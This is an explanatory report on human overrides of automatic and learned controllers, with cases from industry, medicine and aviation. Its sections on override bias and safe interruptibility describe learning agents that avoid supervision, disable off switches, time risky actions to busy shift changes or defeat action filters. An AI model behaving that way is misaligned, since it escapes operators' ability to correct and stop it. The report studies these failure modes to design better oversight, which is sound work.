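Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced machine-learning software that marks possible growths on the video. In examinations without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after.

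If the software caused the drop, skill can fade within months. But the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the doctors' workload or the mix of patients may have changed at the same time. The doctors also kept doing part of their work without the software, whereas operators of a learned controller may not run the equipment by hand for years. Plants that regularly switch the controller off for practice could record the operators' results each time. A slow decline in those results would be better evidence of lost skill than a comparison of two short periods.

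### Whether adding a person improves the result

All of these experiments rest on the assumption that a person should supervise. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested a related assumption, that people and AI decide better together than either does alone. They combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

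On average, a person and an AI working together did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination showed losses on tasks that involved making decisions and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Adding the AI improved the result when people were better on their own, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people could not tell well enough when to rely on the AI and when to rely on themselves.

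This is evidence that a person in the loop does not always improve a learned controller's decisions. It applies most directly to advice about routine choices, such as whether to change a setting to reduce a plant's steam use. If the software makes better choices than the operator on average, and the operator rejects its proposals at random, the plant loses money.

The meta-analysis applies less well to overrides that protect equipment. Few of its experiments resembled a control room, where readings keep changing, the operator can check a second probe, and conditions may fall outside the software's training data. The AI systems studied are also older than today's. Most importantly, the meta-analysis compares average performance, while the owner of a compressor cares more about rare, expensive mistakes.

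An operator with a veto can increase the number of mistakes but reduce their total cost. In an invented example, a learned controller takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong. The operator stops half of the wrong actions but also stops 5% of the 950 right ones, or about 48. This raises the number of mistakes from 50 to about 73. If a wrong action costs 100,000 and a needless veto costs 5,000, the total cost falls from 5 million to about 2.7 million.

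In this example, an operator with a veto is worth having if a wrong action costs more than about 9,500, assuming the operator recognizes half of the wrong actions. If the operator recognizes only one in ten, as might happen after months of faultless automation, the threshold rises to about 47,500.

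## Overrides in service and in accidents

Control systems usually log every override, so an owner can easily count how often operators overrule a learned controller. It is much harder to tell whether the operators were right. Operators who override 6% of a controller's actions may be catching most of its errors or interfering at random.

### When overrides lower the expected loss

The value of an override control depends on five quantities:

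- *q*, the share of automatic actions that are wrong;
- *h*, the chance that the operator overrides a wrong action;
- *f*, the chance that the operator overrides a right action;
- *L*₁, the loss from a wrong action that nobody corrects;
- *L*₂, the loss from a mistaken override.

Allowing overrides lowers the expected loss if

*q* × *h* × *L*₁ > (1 − *q*) × *f* × *L*₂.

The left side is the average loss per automatic action that correct overrides prevent, and the right side is the average loss per automatic action that mistaken overrides cause. Suppose that 2% of a controller's actions are wrong, and that operators override 60% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 actions, they override 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 right ones. Overrides help only if *L*₁ is more than about four times *L*₂ (49 ÷ 12). In general, *L*₁ ÷ *L*₂ has to exceed the number of mistaken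 overrides for each correct one.

The override rate in this example is 6.1%. Very different operators and controllers can produce the same rate:

| Wrong actions (*q*) | Wrong actions overridden (*h*) | Right actions overridden (*f*) | Override rate | Overrides help if *L*₁ ÷ *L*₂ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 0.015 |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 6.1% | 4.1 |
| 2% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 49 |

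In the last row, the operators can't tell right actions from wrong ones, yet their log looks the same as the others.

A high override rate can also be desirable. When the compressor issues a notice about its bearing, 5 in 100 bearings with such readings would fail at full speed. With the costs used earlier, a needless slow-down costs 5,000, and cancelling a needed one adds 895,000 to the expected cost (1,000,000 instead of 105,000). An operator who cancels 60% of the needless slow-downs saves an average of 2,850 per notice, which exceeds the added loss as long as the operator cancels fewer than about 6% of the needed ones. At 5%, this operator overrides 57% of all notices and still slightly lowers the expected loss.

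Improving the controller makes overrides harder to justify. If the share of wrong actions in the first example falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the operators don't change, *L*₁ has to be about 42 times *L*₂. If the operators also become less watchful and *h* falls to 10%, the required ratio rises to about 250. A wrong action that wrecks a compressor can easily cost 250 times as much as a needless intervention, but the owner will have few such errors to learn from.

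The condition assumes that an override prevents the whole loss. If the override comes late and prevents only part of the loss, *L*₁ should include only that part.

### Control loops in manual

The oldest field figure is for conventional feedback loops. ISA cites a control specialist named Ender, who found that plants ran 30% of their control loops in manual mode. A British government energy-efficiency programme took up the problem in 2001 and identified these loops as a primary source of operating losses. The 30% figure is second-hand and predates 2001, so it is only a rough guide to plants today.

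The share of loops in manual also differs from an override rate because it counts all the overrides in force at one moment, however long ago they began. If an operator switches a loop to manual during a disturbance and nobody switches it back, that one override can stay in the count for years. Some of the loops may have been in manual for a good reason, such as a sticking valve that made automatic control oscillate. But the losses that the British programme found suggest that many were not, or that the plants had not repaired the underlying faults.

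### Infusion pumps

Hospitals have much larger records. A "smart" infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream, compares the dose a nurse enters with limits the hospital has set. The roles are the reverse of the compressor's, since the person proposes the action and the software checks it. The nurse can override a *soft* limit by confirming the dose, but a *hard* limit has no override, so the nurse must enter a different dose or stop using the dose-checking software.

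*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between January 2014 and September 2020. The pumps produced about one alert for every three infusions that used the dose limits. Staff overrode 96.4% of the 3.8 million alerts that they could override. Most of these alerts were for a large change in the pump's rate, which nurses often intend when adjusting a dose step by step.

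Staff changed the settings after about 136,000 of the alerts they could have overridden, and hard limits forced another 290,000 changes. The study counted every hard-limit alert as a "good catch", but some of the blocked doses may have been what the patient needed, so these counts don't show that the hard limits were better chosen than the limits staff could override.

The 96.4% override rate could come from staff who considered the alerts carefully or from staff who ignored them. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 alerts are needless, 50 point to real errors, and two teams each override 964. A careful team might override 940 of the needless alerts and 24 of the real ones, and so correct 26 errors. A team that confirms almost everything by habit might override 916 needless alerts and 48 real ones, and correct only two errors.

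Telling the two teams apart requires judging the individual overrides. Souza and colleagues could not do this because they had only totals, without the drugs involved or the reasons for the overrides. All of them worked for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and the data came from a single pump platform. There appears to be no published figure for how many overrides of pump limits were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies of this question for software that checks prescriptions. But prescription warnings arise in a different situation from bedside warnings, so the review's findings would not supply the figure for pumps.

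A smaller study gives a better idea of what the limits can prevent. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in one intensive care unit for newborns from 2014 to 2016. Staff overrode 79% of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum, but they also reprogrammed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after such alerts. The hard maximum blocked 160 attempts, some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. A dose that far above the limit is probably a typing error, so there is little reason to let anyone confirm it. Most of the alerts came from 17% of the infusions, so the hospital could have looked for badly set limits in a fairly small part of its records.

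### Insulin delivery

Hybrid closed-loop systems use readings from a glucose sensor to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin automatically, though the patient still has to enter meals. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* counted how often these systems left automatic mode in children and adolescents. They averaged 5.1 exits a week over three months, falling from 8.4 a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 in the third month.

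These systems can also leave automatic mode on their own, for example when sensor readings are unreliable, so not every exit is an override. The number of exits may therefore have fallen because the children trusted the controller more, because they had learned to keep the sensor working, or both.

A count of weekly exits from automatic mode also misses the patients who give up on it. A child who switches the controller off for good records one exit and then none, which the count would show as an improvement. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started on a closed-loop system. The average share of time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months, and ten children eventually stopped using it.

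People often stop using an automatic controller for reasons that have little to do with its decisions. According to *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, a review, up to a third of the users of one first-generation system had stopped using its algorithm within three to six months. Their reasons included supply problems, discomfort from wearing the device, frustration with the technology and more work than they had expected. Newer systems may do better. Plant operators could similarly switch off a learned controller because its notices were tiresome, even if they had no complaint about its settings.

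Closed-loop insulin controllers are mostly conventional. *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* lists PID control, fuzzy logic and model predictive control among their methods. Some controllers adapt their settings to the patient's recent insulin use, but engineers wrote the rules that turn a glucose reading into a dose.

### Learned controllers

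Almost nothing comparable exists for learned controllers. The accounts of Google's data centres, the Fadhili gas plant and the Yokkaichi distillation column come from developers, suppliers and owners, and none includes an independently checked override rate. The closest figure is the 23% of controllers that operators overruled in Liveline's own small trial. Some plants may have unpublished independent figures. Until they publish them, outsiders cannot tell whether operators overrule learned controllers more or less often than conventional ones, or whether they are right to do so.

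Accident investigations provide some of the information missing from the rates, because investigators reconstruct what the person could see, how much time they had and what the controls did. Two of the best-documented aviation cases, one a failure and one a success, involve conventional automation, while the collision in Tempe, Arizona, involved machine learning.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they pushed the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS followed a fixed rule and acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted whenever a single sensor's reading of the angle of attack exceeded a threshold.

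Pilots could override MCAS in two ways. Trim switches on the control wheel stopped or reversed the movement, but if the sensor still read high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Two cut-out switches disconnected the stabilizer's motor from electrical commands. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they had to move the stabilizer by hand.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, compares how three crews dealt with a faulty sensor. The first crew was flying a Lion Air aircraft in October 2018. After countering several nose-down movements, the captain turned off the trim motor with the cut-out switches. He turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

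A different crew took off in the same aircraft on 29 October. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered with the trim switches but did not switch off the trim motor. They failed to counter the last few movements fully, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The third crew, on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, did use the cut-out switches. By then the stabilizer was holding the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* reports that the aircraft was flying too fast for them to trim it by hand, so they switched the motor back on. About half a minute before the crash, they made two short nose-up corrections. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died in the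 crash.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted stabilizer movement, correct it immediately and follow the memorized procedure, which included using the cut-out switches. It therefore rated the hazard as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", and this rating determined how strict the system's requirements were. Boeing had pilots try out the failure in a simulator, but its engineers produced it by moving the stabilizer directly and did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause it.

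In the air, the faulty sensor triggered MCAS, but it also made the captain's control column shake as a stall warning and set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each of these needed the pilots' attention, and some had their own procedures. NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of so many alerts on the pilots. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that can accompany a failure, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses. In a statement about the recommendations, NTSB said it had not analysed the actions of the pilots in the crashes, which was a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

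Indonesia's final report on the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 named nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). The assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but proved wrong, and the crew was largely unaware of MCAS (GlobalSpec, *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*). A repair shop had also miscalibrated the sensor (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

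The failure therefore began with detection, since one bad sensor could trigger MCAS. Notification made it worse, because the pilots got several alerts and none pointed to the right procedure. Training had not prepared the Lion Air crew for software they barely knew about. The override control worked for the first crew but hampered the third, because cutting out the motor prevented further movements without undoing the earlier ones and took away the easiest way to undo them.

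Training alone was probably not enough to fix this. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the switches in the cut-out position for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later.

An engineer would repeat Boeing's mistake by testing the compressor's overrides with a bad speed command from the learned controller while every instrument works normally. A more realistic test would feed the control system a false temperature, so that the operator has to find the right control while all the resulting alarms sound. The test should also cover what happens after the override, because switching off the learned controller may leave the recycle valve closed, and the operator then needs a working way to open it.

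### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system. The system did all the driving on a mapped route, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data and an inward-facing camera:

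| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches among "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
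| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slow-down | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car had been travelling at about 45 miles per hour (72 km/h) and hit her at 39 (63 km/h).

The software detected the woman early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect her steady movement across the road. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Five years later, the Cruise car in San Francisco also got a pedestrian's location wrong.

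The NTSB says that developing such systems depends on machine learning, but it does not specify which parts of Uber's software were learned. The changing classifications are the kind of error that a learned model can make. The one-second pause was a rule that engineers chose because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber was relying on the operator to intervene, but the software did not alert the operator when the pause began.

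After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked at its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognized the emergency, it would have hit the woman at about 18 miles per hour (28 km/h) instead of 39. This is a best case, because a separate limit on how quickly braking could build up would have delayed full braking by more than a second.

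Alerting the operator earlier would have been difficult. By the NTSB's figures, an operator had to start braking about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time. The average takeover time in the driving studies was 2.7 seconds, so the alert would have had to come about 4.7 seconds before impact, when the software was treating the woman as a stationary object outside the car's path. Only an operator already watching the road could have compensated for the error.

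The operator was not watching the road. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier pass along the same road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to begin responding, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

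NTSB also blamed Uber for relying on the operator's attention without ensuring that she watched the road. Test cars originally carried two operators, but about five months before the collision Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The inward-facing camera could have shown she was using a phone, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and she had completed it 73 times, so she had many chances to learn that the drive was usually uneventful. NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer.

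Uber had also removed a backup that did not depend on the operator. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the collision with 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these figures are optimistic, but a separate track test found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed a lot.

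Detection, notification and oversight all failed in the Tempe crash, but the override control did not. The operator could disengage the automation immediately by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a knob. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system as a factor.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and removed the one-second pause. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking as a result. But it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour (40 km/h), so this does not show whether the pause had been needed at 45 miles per hour.

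### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. An unconscious pilot can't respond to an alert, so the US Air Force gave the aircraft itself the authority to act.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system pulls the aircraft up without waiting for the pilot's consent. *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article in Defense One, notes that the pilot can override the system. Descriptions of the system mention no learned model. It belongs under "act and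 inform" in the four grades of authority.

The system leaves the pilot in control until a collision is imminent. Acting this late means there is less height to spare if the prediction is slightly wrong, but it keeps needless interventions rare, since a pilot who sees the ground coming will normally have pulled up already. If the system intervened earlier, it would interrupt many deliberate low passes, and pilots would have more reason to switch it off.

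It also helps that the outcome is good when an F-16 pilot does nothing, because the aircraft pulls up by itself. When a pilot failed to override MCAS, the nose kept going down, and when the operator in Tempe failed to react, the car drove into the pedestrian. When Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco, the outcome was better than in those two cases but worse than in the F-16. For any automatic function, it is easier for an engineer to check what happens if the person never responds than to establish how often people will respond.

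Testing of Auto GCAS ended in 2010. Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. If the pull-ups were independent, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 560 would fail under the same conditions. The Air Force began to equip F-16s with the system in 2014, and more than 600 had it by 2016. That year it saved a pilot who had lost consciousness. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes this as the fourth confirmed save.

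The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page is undated, so the current total may be higher. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind. It developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, so it has an interest in a good record. Each save also depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is less certain when the pilot might still have pulled up in the last second than when the pilot was unconscious in a dive.

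Detection, time and control were all adequate in these saves, and notification hardly mattered because the aircraft could recover without a response from the pilot. The saves don't show how well the pilot's override works. To make that clear, the Air Force would have to publish how often pilots cancelled a pull-up and how many of those pull-ups were needless. A mistaken cancellation could destroy the aircraft and kill the pilot, whereas a needless pull-up usually delays the mission by a few seconds. To meet the condition for worthwhile overrides, pilots would therefore have to cancel almost none of the pull-ups they need. The override is easiest to justify when the pull-up itself would be dangerous, such as when another aircraft is directly above.

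## Returning to automatic control and learning from overrides

On the first of the two Lion Air flights, the captain switched the trim motor back on without knowing what had gone wrong, and the problem returned almost at once. After operators override a learned controller, or a fallback controller replaces it, they also have to decide when the learned controller may resume. Engineers have to decide what it should learn from the interruption.

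The traditional Simplex design avoids the first decision because its fallback controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. The compressor would stay safe, but its owner would lose the electricity savings that justified the learned controller.

### Conditions for resuming

Suppose the gas leaving the compressor reached 146 °C at 03:00 and the fallback controller slowed the shaft. Four conditions should hold before the learned controller resumes.

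Someone must know why the temperature rose before automatic control resumes. If a technician finds a clogged cooler and cleans it, the temperature is unlikely to rise again in the same way. If nobody finds a cause, the learned controller may have overheated the gas and could do it again.

The sensor readings must be valid. Besides comparing the two thermometers, the operator can check that both readings change when the speed does, because a stuck sensor can display a normal value.

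The compressor must be inside the recoverable region, with a margin, before the learned controller resumes. Phan and colleagues propose two ways to ensure this. The control system can wait until the equipment is a set distance from the point where the monitor would step in, much like the earlier rule that the gas must stay below 135 °C for ten minutes. It can also simulate the next stretch of operation under the learned controller and return control only if the monitor would not have to intervene. In their experiments, the choice of distance or simulation length made little difference. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) similarly requires the system to be safe and stable. Phan and colleagues add that the return rule does not affect safety, since the monitor can always take control away again, but this is true only if the monitor's readings and model are right.

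A named person must authorize the return to automatic control. The monitor can check temperatures, but it cannot detect whether a technician is still working on the cooler. Naming one person makes it clear who has to check, as it does with an alarm.

### Why one good reading is not enough

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the thermometer has a loose connection, and that a loose thermometer still gives a plausible reading 70% of the time. One plausible reading lowers the probability of a loose connection only to 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). Ten independent plausible readings lower it to about 3%. Ten readings taken within 20 seconds are not independent, however, because a loose wire that makes contact now will probably still do so two seconds later. The operator should therefore take the readings over several hours and at different speeds.

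Even a correct reading can be weak evidence about the learned controller. If the gas stays at 130 °C while the fallback is running the compressor, the fallback works, but the learned controller might still have let the gas get hotter.

Test scores have the same weakness. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, trained a simulated robot to install windows. They credited it with 95% success only after it scored at least 95% in three consecutive tests of 100 attempts each. A robot whose true success rate stayed at 90% would still score 95% or more in about 6% of tests by luck. If it were tested every five minutes for three hours, it would have an 88% chance of passing at least one test, but only about a 0.6% chance of passing three in a row.

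### A staged return

The owner can give the learned controller its authority back in stages:

| Stage | What the learned controller does | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | Computes commands that do not reach the motor | The commands stay within limits at several speeds and loads |
| Advice | Displays a speed for the operator to accept or refuse | Operators accept most proposals, and engineers can explain the refusals |
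| Limited control | Sets the speed between 65% and 80% | Several days without a fallback, including a change in gas demand |
| Full control | Uses the whole permitted range | None, but monitoring continues |

Each change of controller should be bumpless, and a new problem at any stage should send the learned controller back to an earlier one.

The first stage is the shadow mode described earlier. Phan and colleagues also use it to retrain the learned controller while the fallback runs the equipment. But nobody sees what the proposed commands would have done. Their software simulates the result one time step ahead. This could reveal a command that would immediately take the equipment out of the recoverable region, but not one that would waste energy for an hour. If the fallback holds the compressor at 60%, shadow mode also can't show how the learned controller behaves at 95%, so the later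 stages are still necessary.

Operators in Yokkaichi reviewed the learned controller's advice for six months before it was first allowed to control the valves. After a technician cleans a cooler, a controller whose software has not changed could reasonably pass through the stages in a few days. A retrained controller needs longer because it is closer to a new one.

### How overrides bias a learning controller

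If a controller keeps learning in service, overrides affect the data it learns from. If operators always slow the compressor at 140 °C, the data never show whether the gas would have levelled off at 142 °C or gone past the limit, so the controller can't learn which of its commands were dangerous.

Phan and colleagues demonstrated a version of this problem with a simulated pendulum balanced upside down. In one method, software replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one and trained the controllers on the replacement. After a million training steps, these controllers still proposed unrecoverable actions in every test run, from 1,000 starting positions. In the other method, the controllers received a penalty for each unrecoverable action they proposed, and after training they proposed none.

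A penalty works well when it marks a real physical limit, but it can backfire when it marks a person's decision to step in, because the controller can then raise its score by avoiding intervention. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) distinguishes two ways this can happen. A controller can steer towards situations with less supervision, for example by disabling an off switch in advance, or it can choose actions that don't trigger an intervention. The paper cites an experiment in which a learning agent found inputs that defeated a filter on its actions. A compressor controller might learn to raise the speed during shift changes, when operators are busy, because doing so then earns a higher score, even if it has no intention to deceive anyone.

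This bias can arise without any explicit penalty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on a trip outside, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its designers consider carrying boxes in more important.

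### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as part of the task. During an interruption, the agent follows a separate *interruption policy*, such as "slow to 50%". An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions do not stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Let *V*\* be the best policy's expected reward from time *t* on, given the agent's history up to then, including all interruptions. Let *V* be the learned policy's expected reward given the same history. Both assume no further interruptions. Safe interruptibility requires *V*\* − *V* to approach zero as *t* grows, whatever the interruption policy and whichever situations trigger it.

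Whether a learning method has this property depends on how it values an action. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both add the immediate reward *r* to the value of the next step, multiplied by a discount factor γ:

- Q-learning uses *r* + γ × (value of the best next action).
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ × (value of the next action that is carried out).

Suppose speeding up the compressor earns a reward of 1 now. In the state that follows, the controller's best action is worth 10, but the operator always slows the machine, which is worth 2. With γ at 0.9, Q-learning values speeding up at 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while Sarsa values it at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If staying slow is worth 5, the Q-learning controller still speeds up, but the Sarsa controller stays slow, avoiding the state where the operator intervenes.

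Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. Its update must use the action that its own policy would have chosen next instead of the operator's. In the example, this raises its estimate from 2.8 to 10 if its policy picks the best action.

Langlois and Everitt extended the analysis to other learning methods and to any change between the action a controller chooses and the action the equipment carries out:

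| Learning method | Next action used to value the present one | Effect of overrides on what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one available | None |
| Modified Sarsa | The one its own policy would choose | None |
| Ordinary Sarsa | The one carried out | May avoid situations where overrides are likely |
| Evolution strategies | None, since only the total reward counts | May avoid such situations, and also actions that trigger an override |

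A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), describes the ordinary version of Sarsa as one that works towards disabling an off-switch.

### What the result leaves out

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and a controller that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A compressor's temperature and pressure vary continuously, and no owner would let the controller try every action. The result also holds only in the long run, so a controller may still be biased after its first year.

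The controller needs to try everything, but it could never explore the states in which operators press the stop button if the button always worked. The proof therefore lets the controller ignore some stop commands at random, less and less often as it learns. One permitted schedule obeys a command at step *t* with probability 1 − *c* ÷ ln *t*, where *c* is at most 1. With *c* at 1, the controller would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps. A smaller *c* reduces this share but slows the learning. On real equipment the override has to work every time, so the owner must accept that the guarantee does not strictly apply.

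Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified the right reward, and they leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safe in the same way. They also exclude scheduled interruptions, such as a stop at 2 a.m. every night, which the agent should prepare for. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses another case they do not cover, in which several agents learn at once. A station with three learned controllers would need this kind of extension, because stopping one compressor changes the data the other two controllers learn from.

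Indifference to overrides also has a drawback. Langlois and Everitt point out that a controller that ignores changes to its actions will also fail to detect and avoid damage to itself. If a worn motor drive can't exceed 80%, a Q-learning controller will keep planning as if 100% were possible. It also won't learn from an operator who slowed the machine for a good reason.

### Learning from interventions

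Some systems are designed to learn from operator overrides. When a person steps in, their action replaces the machine's, the software stores the corrected sequence, and engineers or an automatic process retrain the controller on it.

The record must contain the action the equipment carried out. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) applies the robot's speed and acceleration limits to a human correction before storing it, because trimming it afterwards would pair the stored command with the result of a different one. If a compressor operator types 50% but the drive has only slowed to 62% by the next reading, the record should pair that reading with 62%.

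Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, built such a system for a robot arm that plugs industrial connectors together with a clearance of 0.2–0.4 millimetres. It works as follows:

1. Engineers divide the job into short movements. Fixed programs handle the approach and the final steps, and the robot learns only the fine insertion, in which it controls two directions and one rotation.
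2. An operator guides the arm through 20 demonstrations with a hand controller, and the software stores them.
3. The robot practises by itself, using a camera and a force sensor. A separate model, trained on 20 successes and 20 failures, judges whether the connector is in.
4. The operator can hold down a button to take over at any time. While the operator holds it, human commands replace the robot's.
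5. A second computer process retrains the controller continuously, drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations and half from the robot's recent experience. It sends the updated controller to the robot at fixed intervals.
6. A force limit applies throughout. It allows up to 30 newtons in free movement but shrinks to 5 newtons on contact. In 20 collision tests, the force settled within 1 newton of that value in an average of 0.3 seconds.

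After three hours of training, the researchers tested each version in 20 attempts without human help:

| Version | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SHaRe-RL | 100% | 3.5 s |
| Without human interventions | 45% | 7.5 s |
| Without interventions or demonstrations | 35% | 7.9 s |
| Imitation of the operator only | 80% | 7.4 s |
| HIL-SERL, an earlier method that learns the whole movement | 65% | 7.4 s |
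| Human expert guiding the arm | 100% | 4.5 s |

The share of time under human control fell to zero by the end of training. Twenty successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%, and the researchers trained each version only twice. The difference between 9 and 20 successes suggests that interventions helped, but does not show by how much.

Newer systems show similar results. In *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a pretrained controller stays unchanged while a small second model learns to correct it, and a human correction replaces the second model's output. In an hour of practice with a difficult plug, there were 15 automatic emergency stops without a human and 2 with one. In Johannsmeier and Narang's tests, interventions were 34–64% less frequent when the operator moved the arm by hand than with a hand controller on the same control system. However, these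 figures all come from one trained operator, and the researchers repeated only one of the four tasks. In Jin and Wang's simulated window installation, the success rate was 87% without interventions and 100% with them, using 12 minutes of human control in three hours.

These robots detect within seconds whether the plug went in. A compressor operator who slows the shaft may never learn whether the bearing would have failed, because slowing it can prevent the failure. The robot operators were also working towards the same goal as the software, whereas plant operators override for many other reasons.

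### The noise complaints

Suppose the compressor's neighbours complain about noise at night. Over 10,000 hours of operation, operators slow the machine 20 times because of complaints and 5 times because of bearing damage that technicians later confirm. Each slow-down lasts eight hours, for a total of 160 hours because of noise and 40 because of damage. For another 10 hours, the machine runs at normal speed with a damaged bearing.

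An engineer now retrains the fault detector. No one recorded the reasons for the overrides, so the engineer labels every hour under an override as faulty. This labels all 200 low-speed hours as faults, but only 10 of the 9,800 normal-speed hours (0.1%), so the model learns to treat low speed as a sign of a fault.

The next time operators slow a healthy compressor for the neighbours, the detector raises an alert. If the software responds by keeping the machine slow, the log records the extra hours as further "faults". Missing a real fault costs more. The more the model relies on speed, the closer its score for a damaged bearing at full speed gets to 0.1%, which is below the 0.56% at which slowing down becomes worthwhile.

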